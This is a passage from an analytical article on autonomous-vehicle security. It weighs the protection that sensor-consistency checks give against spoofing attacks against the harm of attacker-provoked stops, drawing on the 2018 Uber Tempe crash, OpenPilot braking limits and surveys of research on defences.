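An easy way to stop cars may also attract people who would never try to cause a crash. The protesters in San Francisco and the man in Denver were willing to immobilise taxis, and there are probably many more people like them than people willing to steer a car into oncoming traffic. If they outnumber would-be killers by more than 100 to 1 and are equally active, they exceed even the higher limit in the example. But so far they have had little reason to use anything more complicated than cones.

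The most serious objection is that an attacker could time stops for maximum harm. They might strand a particular person on a fast road, as the Wuhan failure did to one passenger by accident, or stop a car on a level crossing. Such a stop could be as harmful as the crash the check was meant to prevent. H would then equal C, and the limit would fall to p, or one provoked stop for every ten prevented attempts.

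This objection applies mainly to cars that stop wherever they are. A car that can use its remaining sensors to reach a safe place, which some recovery methods aim to make possible, keeps the benefit of detection with a much lower H. Faster remote assistance would also lower H by shortening the stop. The exchange is probably a gain for a slow taxi with good remote support, but for a car that can only stop in a motorway lane, it is a gain only if deception attempts are fairly common compared with provoked stops, or if very few stops lead to a crash.

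### How repeated alarms can make deception easier

Even harmless stops can lead to a crash later if they persuade engineers to weaken the sensor-disagreement check. Barreno and colleagues recognised this danger for computer networks in 2006, warning that an attacker could degrade a detector until administrators had to disable it, which would leave the network open to break-ins.

A less drastic change can have the same effect on a car. With LD3's allowance of 0.6 metres, an error of about 0.7 metres can go undetected. Suppose a company receives too many alarms and doubles the allowance to 1.2 metres. The undetected error grows to 1.3 metres, the distance at which Shen and colleagues counted a car as leaving a local road. An attack that used to stop the car could now push it to the edge of the road without an alarm.

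Raising the alarm threshold makes sense when ordinary sensor noise causes the alarms, but it works badly against provoked alarms because the attacker can respond with a larger error. Engineers looking at a list of unexplained stops may not know whether noise or an attacker caused them.

Automatic tuning could make the mistake harder to notice. Barreno and colleagues use the term "causative" for attacks that influence the data from which a detector learns. If a company adjusts its detector using recorded drives and labels the provoked alarms as harmless, the attacker has helped set the new threshold. They warn that gradual causative attacks may be hard to detect, and they suggest testing the retrained detector on a set of known intrusions. A car company could do the same by replaying recorded deception attacks after every change to a threshold.

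### Suppressed braking in the 2018 Uber crash

A fatal crash provides evidence that concern about needless braking can lead a company to weaken a protection, although no attacker was involved. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo SUV, had Uber's automated driving system and a person behind the wheel to supervise it.

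According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system classified a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking very abruptly. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the person took over. It did not alert the person when this second began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because of "concerns about false alarms", which could have caused extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

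After the delay, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, without braking hard to make the collision less severe.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The radar first detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
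| 1.2 seconds | The system recognised an emergency and began to suppress braking |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 seconds | The person took hold of the steering wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

The driver looked down for most of the final six seconds before impact and did not brake until 0.7 seconds after it. Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. In a simulation that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo calculated that its braking system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, emergency braking was disabled under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

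The crash had other causes besides the one-second delay. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of Herzberg's earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. By the time it detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away and could no longer stop within its braking limits. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that with immediate braking the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, rather than 39 mph, because the system could increase its braking only gradually. If it could have braked at 7 m/s² at once, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph.

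Uber had reason to worry about needless braking. Its test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB's count does not show how many of these followed unnecessary braking. After Herzberg's death, Uber changed the system so that it would also brake as hard as its limits allowed to reduce the severity of a collision.

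The false alarms that worried Uber were ordinary errors, and the company suppressed emergency braking rather than a consistency check between sensors. It also relied on a person to intervene, an option the operator of a driverless taxi doesn't have. The case still shows that a company may give up the protection of automatic braking because it fears needless stops. An attacker who repeatedly provoked alarms would add to the pressure to suppress them, even if each stop did little harm.

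Driver-assistance systems contain similar compromises. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated attacks on OpenPilot, which drivers can add to many cars. Its firmware blocks commands to brake harder than 3.5 m/s². This limit makes braking for an obstacle that isn't there gentler, but it also means a car at 50 mph needs about 71 metres to stop, compared with 36 metres at 7 m/s².

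In the simulation, emergency braking took priority over this limit. The team notes that some real cars switch off emergency braking while driver assistance is active. Its results suggest that an emergency brake with an independent sensor would be valuable, and that conflicts between safety features need to be resolved. A separate sensor would also let engineers make the assistance system less sensitive to false objects without losing the emergency brake.

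### Whether researchers count provoked stops

Papers on detection usually report how many attacks the detector catches and how many false alarms it raises. The LD3 paper also reports the car's position in its lane. These are useful measures of protection against deception, but none of them shows how little interference would set off the alarm or how long the car would stay stopped in the road.

The two recent surveys have the same gap. Zhang and colleagues group defences into seven types and assess each by how much it limits the size, precision or duration of an error, but they do not assess the stops it might cause. One of the neglected attacks they identify, which is close to this problem, delays the data from one sensor so that the camera and lidar no longer match. This requires much less precision than creating a false object. In their demonstration, a one-second lidar delay made the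 detection software miss a nearby vehicle. A consistency check might have caught the mismatch, but the attacker could then have used the same delay to stop the car.

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception. They define denial of service as overloading a sensor, for instance by blinding a lidar, and describe its result as failed detection or tracking. They do not list provoking a safety stop among attackers' goals. They found that researchers often recommend adding sensor fusion as a defence without testing whether it would detect the attack. They call for defences that compare sensors more carefully, which makes it more important to know what those defences do after an alarm.

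One explanation is that defences receive less attention than attacks. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) says that defences "often remain under-evaluated" and that papers present them as an afterthought. It also says that researchers measure success differently and rarely establish whether an attack makes the vehicle behave dangerously. Without that information, it is hard to estimate p or C, let alone H.

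Exceptions include the 2020 warning by Shen and colleagues about denial of service and the figures for mission delays in papers on drone recovery. Researchers could go further, as Chung and Mok did in network security when they proposed a way to measure the damage from an allergy attack. For a vehicle, researchers could report the weakest interference that sets off the alarm, the distance from which it works, and how long the vehicle blocks the road afterwards. They could also run the same interference against a vehicle without the check to find out how many of the stops the defence caused.
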